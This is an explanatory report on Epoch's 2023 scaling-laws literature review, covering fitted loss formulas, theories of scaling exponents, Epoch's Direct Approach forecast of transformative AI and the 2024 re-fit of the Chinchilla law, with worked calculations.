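# Epoch's 2023 scaling laws literature review and how its findings held up

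## What the review found in January 2023

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the resources used to build it. The usual inputs are the number of adjustable weights in the network (its parameters, N), the amount of training data (D, which for language models is a count of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words) and the number of arithmetic operations used in training (C, in FLOP). For large language models, C is roughly 6ND. Researchers fit these formulas to many small training runs, then extrapolate to a run that would be too expensive to test first. Developers use the result to decide how large a model to build and how much data to collect, and forecasters use it to guess what future models will do.

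*Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) brought this research together for Epoch (now Epoch AI), a group that studies trends in AI. The review is a few pages long, links to a database of fitted laws, and makes five claims about what the literature had established.

### Loss, power laws and exponents

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over some test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable, so most scaling laws include a floor E, the irreducible loss. The part above the floor is the reducible loss, and this is the part that follows a power law:

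L = E + B/D^β

Here B is a constant and β is the exponent. Multiplying the amount of data by ten divides the reducible loss by 10^β, regardless of the starting amount. On a log-log plot, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −β.

A model with a loss of 3.0 and an irreducible loss of 2.0 has a reducible loss of 1.0. If the scaling exponent is 0.3, ten times the data cuts the reducible loss to 0.50 and the total to 2.50. If the exponent is 0.1, the same increase cuts the reducible loss only to 0.79 and the total to 2.79, and halving the reducible loss would take 1,024 times the data.

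Someone who assumed there was no floor and fitted a power law to the same numbers, 3.0 and 2.5, would get an exponent of about 0.08 instead of 0.3.

### The review and its table

Villalobos dated the review 26 January 2023 and excluded work from before 2015. To qualify, a paper had to report empirical scaling laws, propose better formulas or fitting methods, explain scaling theoretically, or connect it to lower-level properties of models. The bibliography lists 28 works, on subjects including translation, recommendation systems and board games. The linked table organizes the known laws by task and architecture.

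Three of the listed papers give a sense of the exponents involved. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasingly large subsets of data in four fields for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which Villalobos treats as the start of the modern study of scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested language models at much larger scales. They found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so doubling a model's size lowers its loss by about 5%, according to Aktagon's course on the paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted parameters and data together in the formula now known as the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives α and β as about 0.34 and 0.28.

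| Task | Fitted by | Input | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German–English translation | Hestness and colleagues | data | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | Hestness and colleagues | data | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | Hestness and colleagues | data | 0.094 |
| Speech recognition | Hestness and colleagues | data | 0.30 |
| Image classification | Hestness and colleagues | data | 0.31 to 0.49 |
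| Language modelling | Kaplan and colleagues | parameters | 0.076 |
| Language modelling | Hoffmann and colleagues | parameters | 0.34 |
| Language modelling | Hoffmann and colleagues | data | 0.28 |

The exponents in this column do not all measure the same thing, so they do not rank how fast each field improves. The range for images comes from a single set of networks, with an exponent of 0.31 for how often the top guess is wrong and 0.49 for how often the right answer is missing from the top five. For translation, Hestness and colleagues got 0.30 and 0.36 when they held network size fixed and allowed for a plateau, and 0.128 when they took the best network at each amount of data. The gap between 0.076 and 0.34 for language models comes largely from the problem described above. Liu points out that early fits set the floor to zero, which biased their exponents. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a later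 survey of the field, responds to problems of this sort with a checklist for people writing scaling-law papers.

### Three regions and two formulas

Villalobos's first claim is that a network's loss curve has three regions as training data increases. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. Past some point its loss falls as a power law, and eventually it levels off at the irreducible loss. Hestness and colleagues sketched this picture and had good evidence for the first two regions. Their image classifiers, choosing among 1,000 categories, stayed near chance until they had roughly 25 training images per category. The plateau was less certain because they reached it only on toy problems.

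A plain power law describes only the middle region of the curve. Adding E accounts for the plateau, but the early part of the curve can still distort the fit. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, using an artificial problem with a known answer. They had a simple classifier sort points on a sphere in 100 dimensions and flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so no method could get below 20% error. A power law with E recovered the true curve only when every data point lay in the power-law region.

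Their remedy was a formula they named M4, one of two that Villalobos recommends for the transitions. He prints it as follows, except that k stands here for a constant that he writes as α, to keep it apart from the exponent on N:

(L − E) / (I − L)^k = A/N^α + B/D^β

I is the loss of random guessing. When N and D are tiny, the right-hand side is very large, and the left-hand side can match it only if L is just under I, where the denominator is close to zero. This bends the curve toward the guessing level. As N and D grow, L approaches E and the denominator approaches a constant, leaving an ordinary power law. The constant k controls how strongly the curve stays near I at the start; with k = 0, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote M4 for one input at a time, such as the number of training examples. Villalobos adapted it to use two terms on the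 right-hand side, but he doesn't test this version in the text of the review.

The second formula comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, and goes by the initials BNSL:

L(D) = E + b·D^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (D/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

The first part is a power law with a floor and exponent c₀. Each factor in the product adds one "break", a bend between two straight segments on the logarithmic plot. Well below the break's location, dᵢ, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Well above it, the factor behaves like (D/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), so the slope steepens by cᵢ. The constant fᵢ sets how sharp the bend is. A negative cᵢ makes the curve shallower and can even turn it upward, which M4 cannot do. Some real curves do turn upward, as in "double descent", where error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. BNSL has more constants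 than M4, with six for a single break and three more for each additional break, while M4 with one input has four or five.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" acknowledges that BNSL can fit almost any smooth curve with enough breaks, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. The better test is whether a law fitted to small runs predicts the results of large ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue for this test using an image model trained on up to 500 million examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all fitted its curve about equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples. A tenfold increase in data leaves 58% of the reducible error with an exponent of 0.24, and 40% with an exponent of 0.40.

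BNSL extrapolated very well in its authors' own tests. It gave the best prediction on 69% of the image tasks in a public benchmark, against 14% for M4, and on 75% of the language tasks, where M4 was never the best. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, later tested the formulas on a wider set of curves and got less one-sided results. In the table, an error of 0.04 means predictions were off by roughly 4%.

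| Curves | Power law with floor | M4 | BNSL | Method of Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification (72 curves) | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks (44) | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Training of large language models (192) | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

M4 and BNSL perform about equally well on the first two sets. BNSL is far better on double descent, as expected, but much worse on the large language models, where even a power law with a floor beats it. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, and it had the lowest average error on all four sets. It also gives a range of outcomes instead of one line. Villalobos's advice was sound for early 2023, but it doesn't settle which of the two formulas to use. For language models, M4, the simpler one,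 looks safer.

The idea of broken power laws has lasted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with the sum of a floor and two power laws. This form can represent only some kinds of break. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues explain in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that such a sum can bend only toward a shallower slope, and that the size of the bend determines its sharpness. Their own formula extends BNSL to several inputs at once.

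### Direct training and transfer

The third claim is that loss in direct training, where the test data resemble the training data, scales predictably and depends little on architecture or training settings. Villalobos makes an exception for the learning-rate schedule, the plan for making updates smaller as training proceeds.

Hestness and colleagues give good evidence for this, but only for the exponent. They compared two quite different kinds of network on next-word prediction and found exponents within about 1% of each other. The exponents for two speech-recognition designs were equally close. Changing the design or the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) moved the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

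Such a shift can still matter a lot. On next-character prediction, one optimiser lowered the curve by about 5% relative to another. With an exponent near 0.094, a developer would need about 1.7 times the data to get the same gain. "Independent of architecture" therefore doesn't mean that architecture is unimportant. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) is also more cautious about how widely the claim applies, concluding that scaling laws do not always carry over between architectures and training strategies.

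The fourth claim concerns transfer, where a developer trains a model on one task ("upstream") and then uses it on another ("downstream"). Villalobos found no universal law for this. Upstream loss predicts downstream performance reasonably well when the two tasks are similar, but not when they differ substantially, in which case the architecture and training settings matter a great deal. This was the biggest problem for anyone who hoped to forecast abilities from loss, and later work on benchmarks has mostly supported the review's caution.

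Villalobos also lists four recent results that he found surprising, because they suggested that the known laws were "less universal than one might have expected":

- Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the laws of Kaplan and colleagues were suboptimal, after choosing better training settings and testing at larger scales. Other researchers have since re-fitted the Hoffmann law in its turn.
- Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that on some tasks loss can fall exponentially with the size of the dataset, which is faster than any power law. They did it by pruning, that is, by keeping only the most useful examples.
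- Tay and colleagues (2022) greatly improved downstream performance with a small amount of extra training on a different objective.
- Caballero, Gupta and colleagues found that nobody can easily predict a break in the curve from smaller runs.

The last of these undercuts BNSL, the formula that Villalobos recommends from the same paper. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but BNSL predicted the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging over unlimited runs, they needed points from 415 examples upward. A formula with breaks can therefore describe a sharp bend once the data reach it, but can't predict one further out.

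The first two results also concern direct training, so there was already some evidence against the claim of predictability when Villalobos made it. He qualifies the claim with "mostly" and the exception for learning rates, which seems about right for the evidence he had.

### Where the exponents come from

Older theories predicted that loss would fall with an exponent of 1 or 1/2. In his fifth claim, Villalobos addresses why measured exponents are usually smaller than 1/2. He was most convinced by the analyses in Sharma and Kaplan (2020) and in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021). Both relate the exponent inversely to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Photographs of an object on a turntable contain millions of pixels, but their intrinsic dimension is one because only the angle changes.

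If a network predicts well near its training examples and worse in the gaps between them, its error depends on the size of those gaps. Halving the gaps takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The gaps between D examples therefore shrink as D^(−1/d), and if error is proportional to the gap, the exponent is 1/d. At d = 10 the exponent is 0.1, as in the earlier example, and each halving of the error again takes 1,024 times as many examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say the exponent should be of the order of 1/d for a network of effectively unlimited size and a loss without sudden jumps. They add that this agrees with observations that exponents tend to be far below 1 and stop depending on the size of the network once it is large enough.

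Liu and co-authors have since put forward a rival explanation, in three papers from 2025 and 2026 that *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* joins together. Liu starts from the model and the way it trains, and derives three separate sources of loss:

- Width, m. A language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This part of the loss falls as 1/m.
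- Depth, ℓ. The layers mostly do similar work, and stacking them averages out their errors. This part falls as 1/ℓ.
- Training time, τ. The model's output function and its loss function together make the gradients fade as the model learns to predict sharply peaked distributions. This part falls as 1/τ^(1/3).

A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. In the best-shaped models, width and depth grow in proportion, so N grows as the cube of either one, and the first two parts merge into a single term in N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D, which gives a second term in D^(−1/3). These are the N and D terms of the Chinchilla form, for which Hoffmann and colleagues measured exponents of −0.34 and −0.28.

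Those exponents were public before the theory, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The separate estimates are a better test. Liu and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data from about 200 reconstructed Chinchilla data points. The width exponent is close to the theory's value, but the depth exponent is too uncertain to be much of a test. The data exponent is below 1/3 by more than its margin of error, which Liu attributes to data being an imperfect proxy for training time. When the team measured training time directly, using the public Pythia models, the exponent was near 1/3.

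The two accounts disagree about what would change an exponent. If Bahri and colleagues are right, loss should scale at a different rate on data with a different geometry. Liu expects the exponents to stay the same in that case and looks to new architectures to improve them. Exponents vary across fields in Hestness and colleagues' results, which seems to favour Bahri and colleagues' view, but those fits mix error measures and mostly omit a floor, and Liu's argument covers only language models and similar systems. For language models, the natural test would be to compare exponents across datasets, fitting the floor each time.

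### What the review leaves out

In Villalobos's formulas, D is a single quantity that doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. That distinction is especially important in Liu's account, where the number of training steps matters more than the supply of new text. Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, is also missing, although Caballero, Gupta and colleagues had already fitted BNSL to curves with inference compute as the input. Villalobos makes no forecasts of his own, either of a future model's loss or of when an ability will appear.

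## From loss to forecasts of ability, 2023 to 2026

Epoch's forecasters needed a law linking compute to loss and took it from Hoffmann and colleagues, not from Villalobos's table. A month after the review, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this Chinchilla law in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* to estimate the compute needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. They thank Villalobos for comments but don't list his review in their references. All the scaling-law papers they cite are in his bibliography, though anyone writing on the subject at the time might have picked the same ones.

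*Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) names three Epoch projects that relied on Hoffmann's fitted values: the compute estimate above, David Owen's study of benchmark scores, and an analysis of training and inference costs by David Atkinson and Villalobos himself. Neither Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which summarises Owen's study, nor its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a long essay by Matthew Barnett, mentions the review. The review was probably useful background for a small team, but there is no sign that any number in its table went into a projection. The forecasts depend on Hoffmann's coefficients, so any error in those coefficients affects the forecasts too.

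### How the Direct Approach works

A scaling law predicts loss, but no one can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model could do a scientist's job. Barnett and Besiroglu's method, the Direct Approach, translates loss into the length of text a model can write before an expert notices that it isn't human work. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", so if no judge can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be at least as good at writing them. But a competent model need not be indistinguishable from a human, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Because developers may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than imitation takes, the method gives only an upper bound on the compute required.

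The first step is to split a model's loss, L, on human text into two parts, the entropy of the text (how unpredictable it is even to a perfect predictor) and the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the irreducible loss E is the entropy, then the reducible loss, L − E, is the divergence.

The divergence also measures how quickly a judge can gather evidence about whether a human or the model wrote a text. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely each of them is to write each token. The evidence from a token is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities, and it adds up as the judge reads. When a human wrote the text, the average evidence per token equals the divergence.

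The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1, or log 9 ≈ 2.20. Since the judge will be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the length of text:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

Strictly, this figure applies to a judge reading human text. For a judge reading the model's text, the relevant divergence is the one in the opposite direction, which can't be calculated from the scaling law. The two divergences are close when the model imitates human text well.

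Human judges learn less from each token than an ideal judge would. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by dividing the evidence a person takes from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor, so a person with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. They call the number of samples a given judge needs to identify the model its k-performance. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the grandmaster could rarely identify the program from a single game.

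The last step uses the Chinchilla law to find the compute that brings the reducible loss low enough. The method treats language as a process whose statistics don't change over time and in which text far enough back no longer affects what comes next. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this is only an approximation.

### A worked example

This report's own calculation uses Epoch's formula and default values. Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its name, has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the law, its reducible loss is about 0.23. An ideal judge would need 1.76 / 0.23, or about 8 tokens, to identify its writing. A person with a slowdown of 53, Epoch's median guess, would need about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

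The target is a scientific paper, which Epoch assumes is about 5,600 tokens long. For the same person to need that many tokens to tell the model's text from human writing, the ideal judge would have to need 5,600 / 53 ≈ 106. The model's reducible loss would then have to be 1.76 / 106 ≈ 0.017, about a fourteenth of Chinchilla's. With compute-optimal training, reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), so ten times the compute removes only 30% of it. Reaching 0.017 would take roughly 20 million times Chinchilla's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10^31 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The compute-optimal model would have around 90 trillion parameters and train on 20 quadrillion tokens, some 16,000 times as much text as Chinchilla had.

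Because the exponent is small, the compute required is extremely sensitive to the two human inputs, text length and slowdown. It grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the ratio of length to slowdown, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by almost 90. The table repeats the calculation for three slowdowns, close to Epoch's 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile. The second length, 21,000 tokens, is the midpoint of Epoch's distribution for the k-performance that transformative AI would need.

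| Slowdown | FLOP for 5,600 tokens | FLOP for 21,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 10^36 | about 10^39 |
| 53 | about 10^31 | about 10^35 |
| 290 | about 10^26 | about 10^30 |

The answers range from about the scale of a large training run to ten trillion times that, even assuming the scaling law is exact. Using the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 lowers the 10^31 in the middle row to about 2 × 10^29.

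### The forecast and its revisions

In May 2023 Epoch built the method into an interactive model that forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch defines transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. The model draws a compute requirement from the Direct Approach, then projects spending on the largest training runs, the compute a dollar buys, and the gains from better algorithms. In each simulation, transformative AI arrives in the first year when the product of these three exceeds the requirement.

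Epoch adjusts the requirement twice before using it. It lowers the probability of values near 10^25 FLOP, because a training run of about that size had already taken place without transformative effects. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch also multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10^25 by five-sevenths. This reduces a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32, a factor of about 1,000.

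The resulting forecast gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year is 2029, the 10th percentile 2025 and the 90th percentile 2084.

These figures come from a model that Epoch revised several times. In July 2023 it added the five-sevenths adjustment and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. In October it changed its estimates for algorithmic progress and for growth in spending. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI was certain to arrive by 2100, and in March 2024 it switched off the interactive version.

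Epoch warns against reading the output as its authors' overall view, and Barnett's own forecast was much later. In his 2023 essay he gave an 18% chance by 2030 and a median of 2045, allowing for regulation, other delays and the possibility that the model was wrong. His most likely year was still 2029. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were more sceptical still. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model still implied transformative AI by 2070 when it used the tournament's inputs, but the forecasters themselves put the probability below 20%. They therefore probably disagreed with Epoch mostly about the method, not about spending or algorithms.

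Nobody can score the forecast yet. The year 2030 hasn't arrived, and because the forecast gave only a 10% chance by 2025, an uneventful 2025 barely counts against it. Nobody can observe the event in the model either, which is available compute exceeding a requirement. Barnett's essay offers a more practical test, which is met if gross world product or world energy use rises above 130% of its previous annual peak, or if fewer than a billion people remain alive. None of these had happened by December 2026.

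The slowdown factor is easier to test. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated judgments of whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the factor directly and show whether it is the same for different kinds of text, as the method assumes.

### Objections and replies

Barnett presented the method in a blog post, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*. He wrote that it might prove useless for forecasting, which he considered "the most likely outcome". He still hoped it would improve on Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, an earlier model based partly on comparisons with the human brain. That model's estimates of the compute required span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

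Readers raised several objections in the comments on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. One was that E is only the limit that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach, and needn't equal the entropy of human text. Barnett agreed, but said the two should coincide for a sufficiently flexible family of models. He also accepted that real models probably wouldn't reach that entropy, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of preceding text.

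This objection is very serious in the worked example, where the target for the reducible loss is 0.017. If E is higher than the true entropy by more than that, a model that follows the law will never reach the target, however much compute it uses. The 2024 re-fit changed E by about 0.13, nearly eight times the target. The method needs a more precise estimate of E than the data support, at least for texts as long as a paper.

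Another reader pointed out that the law doesn't account for data quality. A developer who has already used every scientific paper can keep lowering the average loss with other text, perhaps without making the model better at science. Barnett replied in his essay that exponents look similar across kinds of data even where the coefficients differ, so a forecaster could correct for the problem by adding, say, two orders of magnitude of compute.

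*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. It generalizes Liu's expectation about exponents into the hypothesis that new data change only a scaling law's coefficients. Even if that is right, the correction could still be large. With an exponent of 0.155, using 100 times more compute only halves the reducible loss. If the reducible loss on scientific reasoning starts out five times as high as on web text, the correction is between four and five orders of magnitude of compute.

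The choice of text length is equally disputable. One commenter noted that a short equation can take much thought, so the length of a finished paper may be a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. Others observed that science requires experiments, and that important papers go beyond anything in the training data. Barnett answered that he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences. He said the step from there to transforming the economy was a separate assumption, which he also found questionable.

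Epoch had no measurements to settle either human input, so it polled its own staff. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, tried other values that seemed plausible and found that they could move the median a few decades later. None brought it earlier than 2025, because the model assumes that transformative AI hasn't yet arrived. The published median of 2029 was therefore close to the earliest the model could give, and uncertainty about the inputs would mostly push it later.

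### Predicting benchmark scores

Owen used the Chinchilla law to estimate the loss of language models at 36 sizes, from 11 architectures, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark score. To test the fits, he left out the results of the strongest models and predicted them from those of the weaker ones. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

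Overall scores were fairly predictable. According to Epoch AI's summary, predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were more erratic. Owen could predict over half of them to within 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, and sharp rises were hard to foresee from weak models alone. Averaging over many tasks smooths out these jumps, which helps with tracking general progress but not with predicting when a particular ability will appear.

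Later researchers have improved on this in controlled settings. In one case they used small training runs to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, with a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Researchers have also found that they can sometimes predict accuracy without first predicting loss. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, a simple power law in compute can describe the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Under such a law, if multiplying compute by some factor raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 71%, multiplying it by the same factor again raises accuracy to 84%, because each step halves the negative logarithm of accuracy. For tasks where the model has to write out a solution, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) have fitted similar laws to the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

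In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) pooled existing results and found predictable scaling in only a minority of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The positive results don't really conflict with this, because developers who keep the data, architecture and training method the same avoid most of the changes that could disrupt the trend.

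The positive results don't overturn Villalobos's claim about transfer either. His claim concerned very different upstream and downstream tasks, while most of this work scales up models under one training recipe and tests them on questions in ordinary language. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) comes closer to his question by relating a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. The two losses follow a power law once a floor is subtracted from each, and in some settings this predicts loss better than extrapolating from a single dataset. Transfer between text datasets therefore looks more orderly than the review suggested, but the method doesn't predict success at a task.

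Barnett argued in 2023 that transfer between intellectual tasks was already good enough for compute to be the main constraint, since large models did well on many language tasks with little extra training. He was less sure about robotics, where skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the real world. Villalobos drew much the same distinction between similar and dissimilar tasks, and progress on language benchmarks is weak evidence about the dissimilar ones.

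Epoch now tracks ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index is calculated from the scores of finished models, so it doesn't require estimates of loss, k-performance or slowdown. It can show that progress is speeding up or that one model has overtaken another, but how a score relates to useful work remains uncertain.

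## The Chinchilla law re-fitted, 2024 to 2026

Epoch's forecasts rested on five fitted numbers, and in 2024 a team at Epoch found that some of them were wrong. The numbers come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained over 400 models to learn how a developer should split a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. They estimated the best split in three ways:

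1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size for that budget.
3. They fitted the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses from both sets of runs, and calculated the best split from it.

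In each case the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a). The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These small differences lead to increasingly different model sizes as compute grows. With the compute used for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, the first method recommended 67 billion parameters and the third 40 billion. The team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

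Chinchilla's success therefore supports the first two methods better than the third. But forecasters needed the third because only it gives a loss for any combination of N and D.

### Epoch's replication

Hoffmann and colleagues didn't publish their data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a figure. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

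| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Taken one at a time, only E and β differ significantly. Besiroglu and colleagues found three faults in the original fit:

- It described the recovered data poorly. The new fit was closer for 90% of the runs.
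- Its confidence intervals were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, which doesn't even include their own estimate of 0.46. An interval that tight would have taken about 600,000 training runs.
- It implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, where the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team actually used for Chinchilla.

The poor fit had two causes. The first, which accounts for most of it, was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13%.

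The second problem was that the optimiser stopped too soon. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients in steps until further steps barely reduce the total error. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this after Epoch published its first version. The same mistake produced the narrow intervals. The team had estimated their uncertainty by re-fitting the law to many random samples of the data, but the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values each time, so the fits seemed to agree.

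The new coefficients give a = 0.51, which supports Chinchilla's main advice that parameters and data should grow about equally. By this report's calculation, the optimum for Chinchilla's own compute budget is roughly 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind trained. The uncertainty grows with scale. At 10^26 FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range that covers both a model of 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens and one of 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion.

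Choosing the wrong ratio matters less than this range might suggest, because a model's loss changes slowly near the optimum. Under the new coefficients, training at 70 tokens per parameter would have wasted about 15% of Chinchilla's compute budget.

### How firm the new coefficients are

Derek Jones (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, thought he had found a mistake in the data Epoch read off a figure. The figure's vertical axis has no tick marks, so Epoch had estimated the position of its labels. Jones extracted the points again, using a dashed line that he took to mark 40 billion parameters, and got model sizes about 10% different from Epoch's.

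Besiroglu replied that the line stood at about 39.5 billion. Jones checked this against another panel of the figure and got 39.55 billion, a small difference but enough on a logarithmic axis to explain the 10%. Epoch's label positions imply the same 39.55 billion, so its extraction was probably right. Using Jones's sizes instead hardly changes the result, since β stays at 0.37 and E moves from 1.82 to 1.80.

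*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in the original paper. The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list for their 50 models all differ from the standard formula's results, by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues ran Epoch's fitting code on three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

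The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies less between fits than the coefficients used to calculate it. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five dropped runs back, β rose to 0.45 and E to 1.89, but the best ratio moved only to about 26. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted 217 of Epoch's points by several methods and got values of β from 0.41 to 0.46. The optimiser's starting point also affects the coefficients. *(Mis)Fitting* reports that an optimiser started from Hoffmann's coefficients finished close to them, even though a wider search of the same data found a better fit.

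Epoch therefore corrected β in the right direction, but its estimate of 0.366 isn't settled to three digits, and even the first digit may be uncertain.

### What the re-fit does to Epoch's forecast

Small changes in β matter much more to a forecaster, who extends the law far beyond the data. The table uses different coefficients to repeat the earlier example of a 5,600-token paper and a judge with a slowdown of 53. The figures are this report's own calculations.

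| Coefficients | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 87 | 22,000 | 1 × 10^31 |
| The same, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 | 83 | 42,000 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Rounded exponents and A = 306 | 36 | 42,000 | 9 × 10^30 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 46 | 620 | 2 × 10^29 |
| The same, with the five dropped runs | 40 | 64 | 2 × 10^28 |

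The third row is there because Epoch AI used the rounded exponents in its interactive model, and its description of the model gives A as 306 where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. That looks like a typing error and changes the answer by only a factor of about two. Barnett and Besiroglu also mistakenly left an exponent of 1/(α+β) out of the formula for the best split. With Hoffmann's coefficients, this would shift the recommended model size by about 10%, so it is also harmless.

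The re-fit lowers the requirement by a factor of about 70, almost entirely by reducing the number of tokens. With a higher β, each extra token removes more of the reducible loss, and with a higher E, there is less of it to remove. Putting five of the 245 runs back into the fit lowers the requirement by another order of magnitude.

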